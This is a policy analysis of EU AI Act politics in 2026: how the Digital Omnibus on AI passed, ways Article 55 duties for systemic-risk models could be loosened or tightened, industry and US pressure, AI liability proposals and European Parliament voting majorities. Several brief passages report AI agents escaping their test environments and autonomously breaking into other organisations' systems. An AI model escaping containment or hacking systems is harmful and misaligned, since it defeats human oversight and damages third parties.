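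The Commission keeps some control after it has made a proposal. Under Article 293 TFEU, the Council can change the text against the Commission's will only if every government agrees. Suppose the Commission proposed to postpone one deadline for model providers, and large majorities in Parliament and the Council also wanted to delete the duty to test models. If the Commission objected, a single government could block the deletion, just as it could block a new duty that the Commission opposed. The unanimity rule doesn't apply in conciliation, but few proposals get that far.

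The Commission can also withdraw a proposal at any time before the Council adopts its position. In 2015, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's withdrawal of a proposal on loans to countries outside the EU. Parliament and the Council had wanted to decide on each loan themselves instead of leaving that to the Commission, and the court found that this change would have defeated the proposal's purpose. But it also held that the Commission must give reasons for a withdrawal and has no general veto over legislation.

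Most proposals that the Commission withdraws have no prospect of becoming law. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counted 18 withdrawals in the Commission's latest yearly plan. They include a reform of energy taxation that had made no progress since 2021, according to Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026).

### The omnibus from start to finish

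The Commission split its digital simplification plans into two legislative proposals and put most of its changes to the AI Act in one of them. Lawmakers could therefore consider those changes without first settling the arguments over data protection in the other proposal.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
| 13 March 2026 | Governments agree on the Council's negotiating mandate | 114 |
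| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position | 127 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a deal | 169 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the final text | 209 |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it | 222 |
| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force | 250 |

Once both institutions had their positions, negotiators needed only six weeks to reach a deal, and the final votes were a formality. The European Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved it 13 days later.

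Lawmakers were working on the omnibus against a deadline, since most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have taken effect on 2 August 2026, six days after it entered into force. A bill to amend Article 55 would have no such deadline, because the article already applies, so it could easily take longer.

The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on when standards and other support became available, but to be no later than December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made those dates fixed. Companies therefore got the longest delays the Commission had proposed, 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

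Close to the rules for general-purpose models, the omnibus widened the AI Office's competence, required adequate resources for it and ended the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. Two other changes also affect companies that develop models:

- Article 25(4) now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. A company whose model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. The exemption for open-source suppliers doesn't extend to general-purpose models.
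- A new Article 4a lets model providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct biases. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary, and they must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

Articles 51, 53 and 55 stayed as they were.

The new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material may affect model developers more than any of these changes. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the bans cover not only purpose-made "nudifier" apps but also the sale of any AI system from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. This can include an ordinary chatbot that generates pictures. A law that the Commission presented as a simplification therefore gave some model developers a new safety obligation, although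 it is in Article 5 and concerns their products.

### How far a bill can drift from its subject

A common argument against reopening the AI Act is that nobody can control how it would end up being changed. If the Commission proposed to tighten Article 55, others could use the same bill to weaken it. Companies that lobby for looser rules likewise risk getting stricter ones.

Formal rules limit what Parliament and the Council can add to a bill. Under Parliament's rules of procedure, an amendment is inadmissible if it doesn't directly relate to the text it would change. In 1997, in a dispute between Eurotunnel and the ferry company SeaFrance, the Court of Justice upheld temporary rules on duty-free sales that the Council had added to the Commission's tax proposals, because they fell within the proposals' original scope. By that standard, it would be hard to keep changes to Article 55 out of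 a bill that already changed the chapter on general-purpose models, but easier to keep them out of a bill on medical devices.

In practice, lawmakers have a lot of freedom to change a proposal when they agree with each other. The Commission's omnibus proposal covered the AI Act and a law on aviation safety. Parliament and the Council added two measures that the Commission had not proposed: the bans, which made the rules stricter, and changes to the EU's machinery law, which made them lighter by sparing manufacturers from overlapping rules.

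They also scaled back some of the loosening the Commission had proposed. The original Act required companies to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this duty with a task for itself and the member states. The final law keeps a duty on companies, but only to "support the development" of their staff's knowledge, without requiring any particular level.

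The omnibus supports both halves of the argument, at least for the Act as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that Article 55 is in danger whenever the Act is open to amendment. The Act was open for eight months, and companies had already asked for a pause in the model rules, yet Parliament and the Council left those rules alone. The August deadline probably helped, since each additional dispute made them more likely to miss it.

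The outcome was different for the EU's deforestation law. In October 2024 the Commission proposed only to postpone the law by a year. Parliament voted to add a category of "no risk" countries with lighter requirements, but the Council refused, and the final text contained only the delay. An amendment needs support from both Parliament and the Council, and if the Commission opposes it, the Council must approve it unanimously.

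A bill that rewrote Article 55 would still be riskier than either of these cases, because amendments to loosen or tighten the article would clearly be admissible. Supporters of stricter rules can reduce this risk by asking for a separate law that doesn't amend the AI Act. The Commission took this approach with its planned EU Kids Act, which it expected to cover AI chatbots as well as social media, according to *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). A separate law can add obligations for AI companies, but it can't settle doubts about what Article 55 covers, such as whether it applies to models that a company only uses internally.

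### A fast bill to stop the clock

The quickest way to loosen Article 55 by law would be a short bill that only changes dates, known in Brussels as "stopping the clock". The EU did this for sustainability reporting in 2025. The Commission proposed a two-year delay for many companies on 26 February, Parliament used its urgent procedure, and the delay entered into force on 17 April, 50 days later.

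The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models are harder to postpone because they have applied since August 2025. A bill would have to suspend them, and lawmakers could do that in several ways.

Lawmakers could suspend Article 55. Providers of systemic-risk models would then have only the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53, although signatories of the code of practice could continue its safety measures voluntarily. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to investigations into earlier breaches. If they left this open, a provider under investigation would have an incentive to drag out the case and argue that the Commission could no longer fine it.

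Legislators could instead suspend the Commission's power to impose fines. This would leave the duties formally intact and be easier to defend in public. The Commission could still ask for information, but a provider that refused would face little consequence.

The mildest version would push back the 2 August 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. This is the only important deadline for model providers that is still ahead, so changing it would most resemble an ordinary postponement. The change would affect only older models, which are rarely the most dangerous.

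A temporary suspension can also last longer than planned. After the first one-year delay to the deforestation law, lawmakers agreed on another in December 2025. A fast bill could just as easily tighten the rules. For example, two sentences would be enough to add a company's "own use" of a systemic-risk model to the definitions. Either kind of bill can move this quickly only if nearly everyone involved refrains from adding to it.

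### Pressure from industry and the United States

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause. In November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, but not the rules for general-purpose models.

The companies mainly argued that the rules were unclear and overlapped with others, and that the supporting documents had come too late. Those documents now exist for general-purpose models, so the argument is much weaker for those models. It still applies to providers near the compute threshold, which may have to prepare for duties that might no longer apply to them if the Commission changes the threshold.

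Cost is the other common complaint. For *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's simplification drive, and many found it too slow, too expensive and too complicated. A representative of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules and bad at removing them. These complaints are about regulation in general. The duties in Article 55 apply to a small number of developers, most of which can afford them and already test their models for dangerous capabilities. The cost is a greater burden for a company of Mistral's size, but raising the threshold would fix that without weakening the duties for everyone else.

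Academic critics also think the omnibus did too little, though not because of the model rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus changes were mostly cosmetic. In her view, the EU has gained time without fixing the underlying problem.

Some in the industry doubt that binding safety rules are needed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2026 that competition already gives AI labs a reason to build safely (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Competition does give labs some reason, since a company whose products misbehave loses customers, but it gives them much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. The organisations that AI agents broke into during the summer were not necessarily customers of anyone involved. Customers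 also can't easily see how well a lab contains its unreleased models.

The US government's objections are partly about innovation and partly about trade. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That November, days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower American tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Soares and Jahangir report that US officials have also argued that slowing AI development could give China an advantage.

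The argument about China applies more strongly to rules that limit what American companies can do at home than to rules on access to the EU market. A Chinese company that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU has the same duties as an American one. Article 55 doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop models, but it can slow companies down if they have to finish a risk assessment before a release. A Chinese competitor that doesn't sell in Europe avoids even that delay.

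The Act does not distinguish between firms by nationality, so the complaint that EU rules single out American firms is harder to defend. Its duties do fall mainly on American firms, because they build most of the leading models. The US government therefore has a commercial interest in the rules, while European governments have only a small one.

The effect of this pressure is hard to judge. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate. The omnibus gave companies much of what they wanted. But it mostly relaxed the high-risk rules, which burden many European manufacturers, and left alone the model rules, which mainly burden American labs. If American pressure had determined the outcome, the omnibus would more likely have relaxed the model rules instead.

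The labs also disagree with each other. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on competing labs to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day, Stanciuc reports. Supporting a coordinated slowdown does not imply support for the AI Act, and Amodei looked to the US government for the exemption from competition law that the labs would need. But the industry has a harder time arguing that Article 55 is excessive while several of its leaders say the technology is advancing too fast.

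### The Commission's plans

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used Amodei's phrase four days later in her annual address to Parliament, calling for Europe to "pace the frontier". She said that more capable models could enable hacking on a scale nobody had thought possible, and mentioned AI agents that had escaped from their environments. She argued that since the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on self-improving models, the EU should be equally clear.

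Von der Leyen committed to fairly little in the speech. The European Commission's summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists three initiatives on AI: a meeting with the main labs about how Europe can support their efforts, continued work with partner countries on evaluation and early warning, and programmes for AI in industries such as health and transport. She gave no date for the meeting and didn't name the companies she would invite. She described the AI Act as a crucial part of the guardrails, and none of the three initiatives is an amendment to it.

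AI labs could slow down voluntarily without an amendment to the Act. The Commission enforces EU competition law, so it could tell them which forms of coordination it would accept. It can already act against an individual model that poses a systemic risk, but it could not order all developers to wait between models or to stop training above a certain level of capability, because the Act contains no such duty. If voluntary efforts failed, the Commission would have to propose a law to replace them.

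Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, welcomed von der Leyen's directness about the risks in her speech. But he told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked "clear red lines" and a plan for a system that nobody can show to be under human control. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics in Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked that the Commission's president had repeated a company's rhetoric almost word for word.

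The Commission's other plans point towards more simplification. In November 2025 it began a Digital Fitness Check, a broad evaluation of how the EU's digital laws work together. Until 11 March 2026, companies and others could submit examples of overlapping obligations, repeated reporting and unnecessary complexity. The results may lead to further simplification or other policy changes, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. Because the Commission asked mainly about burdens, it will probably collect more evidence for removing rules than for adding them. Article 55 overlaps with other laws in places. For instance, a provider may have to report the same security incident under both the AI Act and cybersecurity rules. Merging such reports would save work without reducing safety, as long as the AI Office still received the information.

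The European Commission continues in the same direction in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, where it promises to "address regulatory simplification opportunities in the transport, housing and digital areas". It doesn't specify which digital laws it means, so the AI Act may or may not be among them. In *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed the mention of digital rules. The Commission also lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the challenges facing the EU, alongside Russian attacks and extreme drought.

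Simplification has become a central part of the Commission's record. *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) put the savings from the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals at around EUR 17 billion a year. The work programme gives EUR 22.3 billion, a figure that includes other measures and assumes that all of them take full effect. Because the Commission measures its success this way, it has a reason to look for further cuts, although cutting Article 55 would add little to the total because it covers so few companies. The Commission also wants to focus on finishing proposals already under negotiation, which leaves less room for new ones in 2027.

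Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, would probably lead any proposal to amend the AI Act. She said in her yearly progress report that she intends to pursue a thorough "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said on 23 November that simplification "does not mean deregulation".

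Virkkunen has also resisted calls for stricter rules. At an AI summit in Dublin in October, she repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Her position makes a proposal to tighten Article 55 unlikely in the near term and a proposal to weaken it somewhat awkward, since she would be cutting back rules she has just called sufficient.

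### Calls for a law on AI liability

Some MEPs want to make AI companies pay for the damage they cause. Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak all spoke of gaps in the law after the summer's incidents. Uuk said that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiments cause harm.

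The EU has tried to legislate on AI liability before. In October 2020 Parliament, with Voss as the lead MEP, asked the Commission under Article 225 to propose a law on civil liability for AI. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The draft would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant rule, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

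The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap. From 9 December 2026, national rules based on it must let people claim compensation for harm caused by defective software, including AI, without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company must rely on ordinary national law, under which it usually has to prove fault. The directive also concerns products on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that escapes during testing.

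A new liability law could strengthen Article 55 without amending it. The AI Office has few staff and may never examine most incidents, but victims have their own reasons to investigate and sue. If the law made it easier for victims to win damages when a provider had breached Article 55, providers that ignored the article would risk paying damages as well as a fine from the Commission. Insurers might also demand better safety measures before covering a developer.

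The objections that helped defeat the first proposal still apply. Many companies thought the Product Liability Directive made it unnecessary, and it would have relied on 27 national systems of fault-based liability, with different results in each. Courts might also struggle to decide what a careful developer would have done in a field that changes every few months. A law limited to systemic-risk models would answer some of these objections, because it would spare small companies and could refer to the safety measures in the code of practice.

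Reviving the law would take years. The Commission would have to reverse its 2025 decision, and Parliament and the Council would have to settle a question on which they made little progress the first time. If the law were again a directive, member states would then typically need about two years to write it into national law. Even if the Commission proposed it in 2027, victims could probably not rely on it before 2030.

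## Majorities in the European Parliament

The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group, holds about a quarter of the seats in Parliament. Neither the left nor the right can win a vote without it unless they vote together. The EPP can form a majority with the centre or with the groups to its right, and it has done both since November 2025. On AI it has so far worked with the centre. A coalition that can pass an amending law may be too small to stop a delegated act, because the two decisions need different majorities.

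### The majority each route needs

Parliament adopts its first-reading position on a law by a majority of the votes cast. But an objection to a delegated act needs a majority of Parliament's component members, which is 361 of the 720 seats regardless of how many members attend.

| Decision | Votes needed | Effect of abstaining or staying away |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a first-reading position | More for than against | None |
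| Amend or reject the Council's text at second reading | 361 | Same as voting against |
| Ask the Commission to propose a law | 361 | Same as voting against |
| Object to a delegated act | 361 | Same as voting against |
| Revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts | 361 | Same as voting against |
| Pass a resolution criticising guidelines or the code of practice | More for than against | None, but the resolution has no legal force |

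The difference can be large. On 26 March 2026, a Green amendment to a bill on child sexual abuse material online passed by 307 votes to 306, according to the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026). An objection to a delegated act with the same result would have fallen 54 votes short. Parliament voted that day on three objections, which concerned the climate impact of buildings, a list of energy projects and methods for certifying carbon removals, and all of them failed. The first, from the right-wing Patriots for Europe, received 208 votes, and the second, from the Greens and some individual members, received 79.

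An MEP who dislikes a new compute threshold but doesn't want a fight over it can therefore abstain, and the threshold will take effect. This helps the Commission whether it raises or lowers the threshold. If 654 members attend, as in the final vote on the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026, an objection needs votes from 55% of them. Fewer members may attend a vote on a technical measure, which would raise that percentage.

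### The coalitions

Parliament has eight political groups and some members who belong to none. The table compares their seats at the start of the term, from the European Parliament (2024), with those in June 2026, when two seats were vacant. The June 2026 figures are the sum of voters and absentees in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

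| Group | Position | July 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right | 188 | 184 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre-left | 136 | 136 |
| Patriots for Europe (PfE) | Nationalist right | 84 | 85 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National-conservative | 78 | 81 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 77 | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 53 | 53 |
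| The Left | Left | 46 | 45 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | Far right | 25 | 27 |
| Non-attached | Various | 33 | 30 |
| Total | | 720 | 718 |

The next table shows how far each possible coalition is from 361. The last column includes only the members who voted in June, on the assumption that all of them vote the same way.

| Coalition | Seats | Compared with 361 | Votes at June's attendance |
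|---|---|---|---|
| EPP, S&D and Renew | 397 | 36 more | 365 |
| EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens | 450 | 89 more | 411 |
| EPP, ECR and PfE | 350 | 11 fewer | 320 |
| EPP, ECR, PfE and ESN | 377 | 16 more | 342 |
| S&D, Renew, Greens and The Left | 311 | 50 fewer | 284 |

The groups to the left of the EPP fall short of a 361-seat majority even with the support of every non-attached member. The three groups to its right together have only 193 seats. *Europe after the elections* (Kaczynski, 2024) concluded that the balance of power had shifted from Renew to the EPP after the 2024 elections.

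The EPP, S&D and Renew together have 36 seats more than they need to pass an objection, but absences can remove almost all of that margin. If attendance matched June's, five defections would be enough to defeat an objection backed by all three groups. In the June vote on the omnibus, 27 of their members voted against or abstained. An objection to a new threshold would therefore probably need the Greens' support as well, or an unusual effort to get members into the chamber.

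If attendance matched June's, the EPP and the three groups to its right would have 342 votes against at most 312. That would be enough to adopt a first-reading position that weakens Article 55, but 19 short of the 361 needed to block a delegated act. If the Council then adopted its own text and the bill went to a second reading, they could not amend that text either, because amendments at that stage also need 361 votes.

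The EPP also has a political reason not to object to the Commission's delegated acts, because both von der Leyen and Virkkunen belong to its political family. Without the EPP, an objection would need votes from both the left and the right, which would probably dislike a new threshold for opposite reasons.

### Majorities with the right

In November 2025 the EPP voted with groups to its right on the sustainability omnibus, a bill to reduce companies' duties to report on their environmental and social impact and to check their supply chains. In October the EPP had backed a compromise with S&D and Renew, but Parliament rejected it in a secret ballot by 318 votes to 309. On 13 November Parliament adopted a position with deeper cuts to these duties by 382 votes to 249. The EPP voted with PfE and ESN, with backing from ECR, a combination the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) calls atypical.

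Majorities of the EPP and the groups to its right have since become less unusual. On 25 November 2026 Parliament adopted its position on speeding up environmental impact assessments by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions. The EPP again won with votes from ECR, PfE and ESN, while S&D and the Greens opposed the text and Renew split, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*.

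Both results were above the 361 votes needed to block a delegated act, so the right can reach that majority when its members care enough about the subject and some Renew MEPs vote with it. It probably couldn't rely on this for a change in the compute threshold, which interests far fewer MEPs than red tape for companies in general.

The sustainability vote also affects negotiations in which the EPP works with the centre. S&D and Renew know that if they refuse a compromise, the EPP may be able to pass something they like even less, so they have a reason to accept more deregulation than they want. Roll calls don't show how often this happens.

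### The votes on the Digital Omnibus on AI

The EPP kept to its agreement with the centre on the AI omnibus, both in the March 2026 vote on Parliament's negotiating position and in the June vote on the final law. The March figures in the table come from counting the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), and the June figures come from HowTheyVote.eu.

| Group | March: for, against, abstained | June: for, against, abstained |
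|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167, 0, 0 | 167, 0, 1 |
| S&D | 101, 2, 3 | 114, 4, 11 |
| PfE | 83, 0, 0 | 20, 6, 51 |
| ECR | 74, 0, 0 | 13, 0, 62 |
| Renew | 57, 0, 12 | 57, 0, 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 38, 7, 3 | 35, 2, 9 |
| The Left | 9, 25, 3 | 8, 31, 2 |
| ESN | 25, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 22 |
| Non-attached | 15, 11, 0 | 9, 14, 5 |
| Total | 569, 45, 23 | 423, 57, 174 |

The main change was on the right, where PfE, ECR and ESN together cast 182 votes in favour in March but only 33 in June. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member who worked on the bill for his group, said in the debate on 15 June that ECR would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Renew, PfE and ESN also thought the simplification did not go far enough. PfE tried to have the deal rejected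 but lost by 468 votes to 135.

The law would have passed without the right's support. The EPP, S&D and Renew supplied 338 votes, and only 241 were necessary because so many members abstained. Objecting to a delegated act would have taken more than those 338 votes, but the three groups had enough with the Greens, who brought the total to 373.

The March votes on individual amendments are better evidence of the EPP's choice. ECR and PfE forced recorded votes on 17 of their own amendments. Parliament rejected all of them, and none received more than 220 votes. On a PfE amendment about when parts of the Act would start to apply, the Slovenian Branko Grims was the only EPP member to vote in favour. The Left's amendments in the other direction also failed in recorded votes, with between 66 and 90 votes for each.

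Two of the PfE amendments indirectly concerned the rules for models. One would have deleted the omnibus's changes to Article 75, which widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, and was rejected by 443 votes to 195. The other would have made it simpler for smaller companies to comply with some of the high-risk rules, but only if they or their supplier had trained the AI with computing capacity in the EU. Members voted on the two parts separately. The simpler rules received 206 votes and the condition 112, so many members who supported the simpler rules did not vote for the condition.

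### Splits within the groups

The EPP was almost completely united in both votes, but other groups were divided, often by country. In June, seven French members voted for the omnibus, nine voted against and 57 abstained. Swedish members supported it by 19 votes to two, and German members by 66 to 11, with 13 abstentions.

*AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, so the French abstentions did not come only from the right. The split in Renew was already visible in March, when members elected in France cast 11 of its 12 abstentions, though Valérie Hayer, the group's French leader, voted in favour. Three French Socialists, Christophe Clergeau, Murielle Laurent and Chloé Ridel, stated for the record after the March vote that they had meant to abstain.

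On the left, nine members voted for the omnibus in March, eight of them from Italy's Five Star Movement. Some of the 20 Patriots who voted for the final law were probably Czech, since Czechia's members backed it 17 to 0 and the largest Czech party in Parliament belongs to that group.

Renew's divisions matter most for later votes. The group has 77 members, and the centre's majority shrinks quickly if a large national delegation doesn't vote with it. Renew's French members might well not object to a higher compute threshold, which their government has asked for.

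### What the votes predict about systemic-risk models

Parliament has not yet held a vote that shows what it would do with Article 55. Groups tabled 34 amendments for the plenary in March, and none targeted Articles 51, 53 or 55. This is some evidence that weakening the extra duties was not a priority even for the right. But the Commission's proposal did not change those articles, so an amendment to them might have been inadmissible.

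The votes in favour are also hard to interpret. According to Pisonero Hernández, the Greens and The Left argued that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act. Most Greens still voted for the omnibus, and both groups welcomed the new ban on apps that create fake nude images. The Green votes therefore do not imply general support for lighter rules. Members on the right who abstained in June did so because they wanted more simplification, not to keep the high-risk rules.

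Judging by these votes, the EPP will probably work with the centre when the centre gives it most of what it wants. In the AI omnibus, it got long delays for the high-risk rules, and it needed a quick deal before August. S&D could accept the deal too. Kristian Vigenin, the Bulgarian who handled the bill for S&D in the civil liberties committee, welcomed the compromise and said it had protected the Act's main aims, according to Дума's *Европейският парламент одобри гаранции за защита на гражданите* (2026).

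It is not clear what the EPP would want from either coalition on Article 55. It argued for the sustainability omnibus on the grounds that thousands of European companies faced too much paperwork, but the systemic-risk duties affect hardly any of the firms that lobby its members at home. Raising the threshold for these duties to help Mistral would be easier to argue for, but the Commission can do that without needing Parliament to vote for it.

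### Members who have taken a position

In autumn 2026, the EPP's Axel Voss criticised the Commission's enforcement as too weak. He also complained that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models, as Uuk told Jahangir in October. Voss voted for the omnibus in March. These positions are compatible, since someone can want both fewer obligations for a manufacturer that uses AI and closer supervision of the companies that build the most capable models.

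However, one dissenting vote matters little in a group that votes 167 to nil. Voss can affect the outcome mainly by persuading his colleagues before the group decides its position.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the original Act, has concentrated on liability. In the same programme, published on 18 October, he discussed how to divide responsibility among the many companies involved in building and selling an AI product. He did not take part in the March vote on the omnibus. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who is also concerned about liability, supported the omnibus.

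In November Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the Greens group, and Lukas Sieper, a German in Renew, signed an open letter on AI safety to the European Council. It calls for full enforcement of the Act and the code of practice, with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, the letter also says the EU should be able to check what providers report about their compute and test results, and should support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Both MEPs had voted for the omnibus in March.

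None of the letter's demands would add duties to Article 55, and the Commission could meet most of them under the existing Act. Voss's criticism is also mostly about enforcement. Parliament has few direct ways to make the Commission enforce a law more strictly, but it can push for more money for the AI Office in the EU's annual budget. Budget amendments also need 361 votes.

These members come from all four groups of the broader centre, which together have 450 seats. That makes a cross-party initiative on enforcement or liability plausible. But five or six interested members are not a majority, and none of the four groups has committed to stricter rules for systemic-risk models.

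Members on the right focus mainly on competitiveness. After the committee vote in March, Müller called the omnibus a partial step and asked lawmakers to "remove obligations that cannot be implemented in practice". He objected to "a system that prioritises control over creativity". Assita Kanko, a Belgian ECR member, was milder, saying that Europe had to balance fundamental rights and innovation and risked falling behind if its rules became too complex.

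ECR has also asked for more scrutiny of the Commission. Müller regretted that the committees had rejected an amendment requiring the Commission to keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. He argued in the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* that such records mattered because the Commission was gaining significant powers under the Act. The amendment would not change providers' safety duties, but it would make quiet concessions by the Commission harder. A member who worried that the AI Office was too lenient could therefore support it too.

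Other proposals from the right are harder to classify as loosening or tightening the rules. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by a European transport technology partnership, reports that ECR wanted to exempt low-risk AI systems that companies use internally for essential business operations. This proposal concerned systems rather than models, but it suggests that ECR might resist extending Article 55 to models in internal use. PfE's Virginie Joron and Jaroslav Bžoch wanted the Act to state that legislation must not impede investment in AI, while their group also proposed banning AI systems that manipulate child sexual abuse material. Mary Khan of ESN wanted sensitive personal data used to correct biases to be kept strictly separate from the data used for general model training.

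### Which committees lead

Most of the work on a bill happens in committee. The lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position and negotiates with the Council, while the other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the bill. By the time the whole Parliament votes, members can often only accept or reject a negotiated package. In June, for example, ECR's amendments never came to a vote because a majority had already backed the deal.

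Parliament's committees on internal market and consumer protection and on civil liberties shared the lead on the AI omnibus, as they had on the original Act. According to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026), the rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, for the internal market committee and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for the civil liberties committee. McNamara also co-chairs Parliament's working group on implementing and enforcing the Act.

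Joint leadership makes it harder for one side to take over a bill. The rapporteurs' first draft contained only what they could both agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and the other groups had to propose the rest. One committee's rapporteur came from the EPP and the other's from Renew, so the obvious course was to seek an agreement in the centre. A single EPP rapporteur could more easily have sought votes on the right.

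The committees adopted their report on 18 March by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). They approved the final deal on 2 June by 93 votes to four, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). Support for the deal was 83% in the committees but 65% in the whole Parliament two weeks later. A large committee majority is therefore a poor guide to how the right will vote in the end.

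The industry committee, which deals with research, energy and industrial policy, had no leading role. The adopted text (European Parliament, 2026) lists opinions from the committees on transport, culture and legal affairs, but none from industry. A bill only on general-purpose models could lead to a dispute over the industry committee's role, because the committee could argue that it knows more about computing and competitiveness. Its involvement would probably draw more attention to the cost for European developers. A new liability law would more naturally go to the legal affairs committee, for which Voss led Parliament's 2020 request.

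The committees responsible for the Act would be the first to examine a new threshold set by delegated act, and they could propose an objection. Political groups can also table an objection, as several did on 26 March. The committees' support would still help, because most members will have no view of their own on how many floating-point operations the threshold should be and will follow their group's specialists.

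### The June 2029 election

Polls this far ahead are a poor guide to the result, since 27 national campaigns will decide it, but it is easier to work out how large a shift would change the possible majorities. With 11 more seats between them, the EPP, ECR and PfE would reach 361, and the EPP could form a majority with parties to its right without relying on ESN, the group furthest to the right. The EPP, S&D and Renew would need the Greens or another partner for a majority of all seats if they lost 37 seats between them.

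The effect of a change in seats also depends on which group loses them. A seat that moves to ECR from either the EPP or Renew weakens the centre, but only a seat from Renew strengthens the right as a whole, because the EPP already counts as part of the right. The changes so far this term have been small. By June 2026 the centre had lost four seats and the right, including the EPP, had gained two. The three groups to the right of the EPP would need another 168 seats to form a majority without it, so a majority on the right will very likely still need the EPP after 2029.

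| Decision | Timing | Who handles it in Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to a new threshold adopted in 2027 or the first half of 2028 | Within three or six months of adoption | The current Parliament |
| Response to the Commission's 2028 reports | From August 2028 | The current Parliament, with little time to pass a law |
| Opposition to renewing the Commission's delegated powers | By about 1 May 2029 | The current Parliament |
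| Response to the first review of the whole Act | From August 2029 | The new Parliament |
| Any proposal from the next Commission | Probably 2030 or later | The new Parliament |
| Response to the 2031 assessment of enforcement | From August 2031 | The new Parliament |

A bill still in progress at the election can carry over to the new Parliament. Unfinished committee work normally lapses unless the new Parliament decides to continue it, but a first-reading position that Parliament has already adopted remains valid. Negotiators from a more right-wing Parliament could therefore inherit a position adopted by the current centre, and would have to defend it or try to move away from it.

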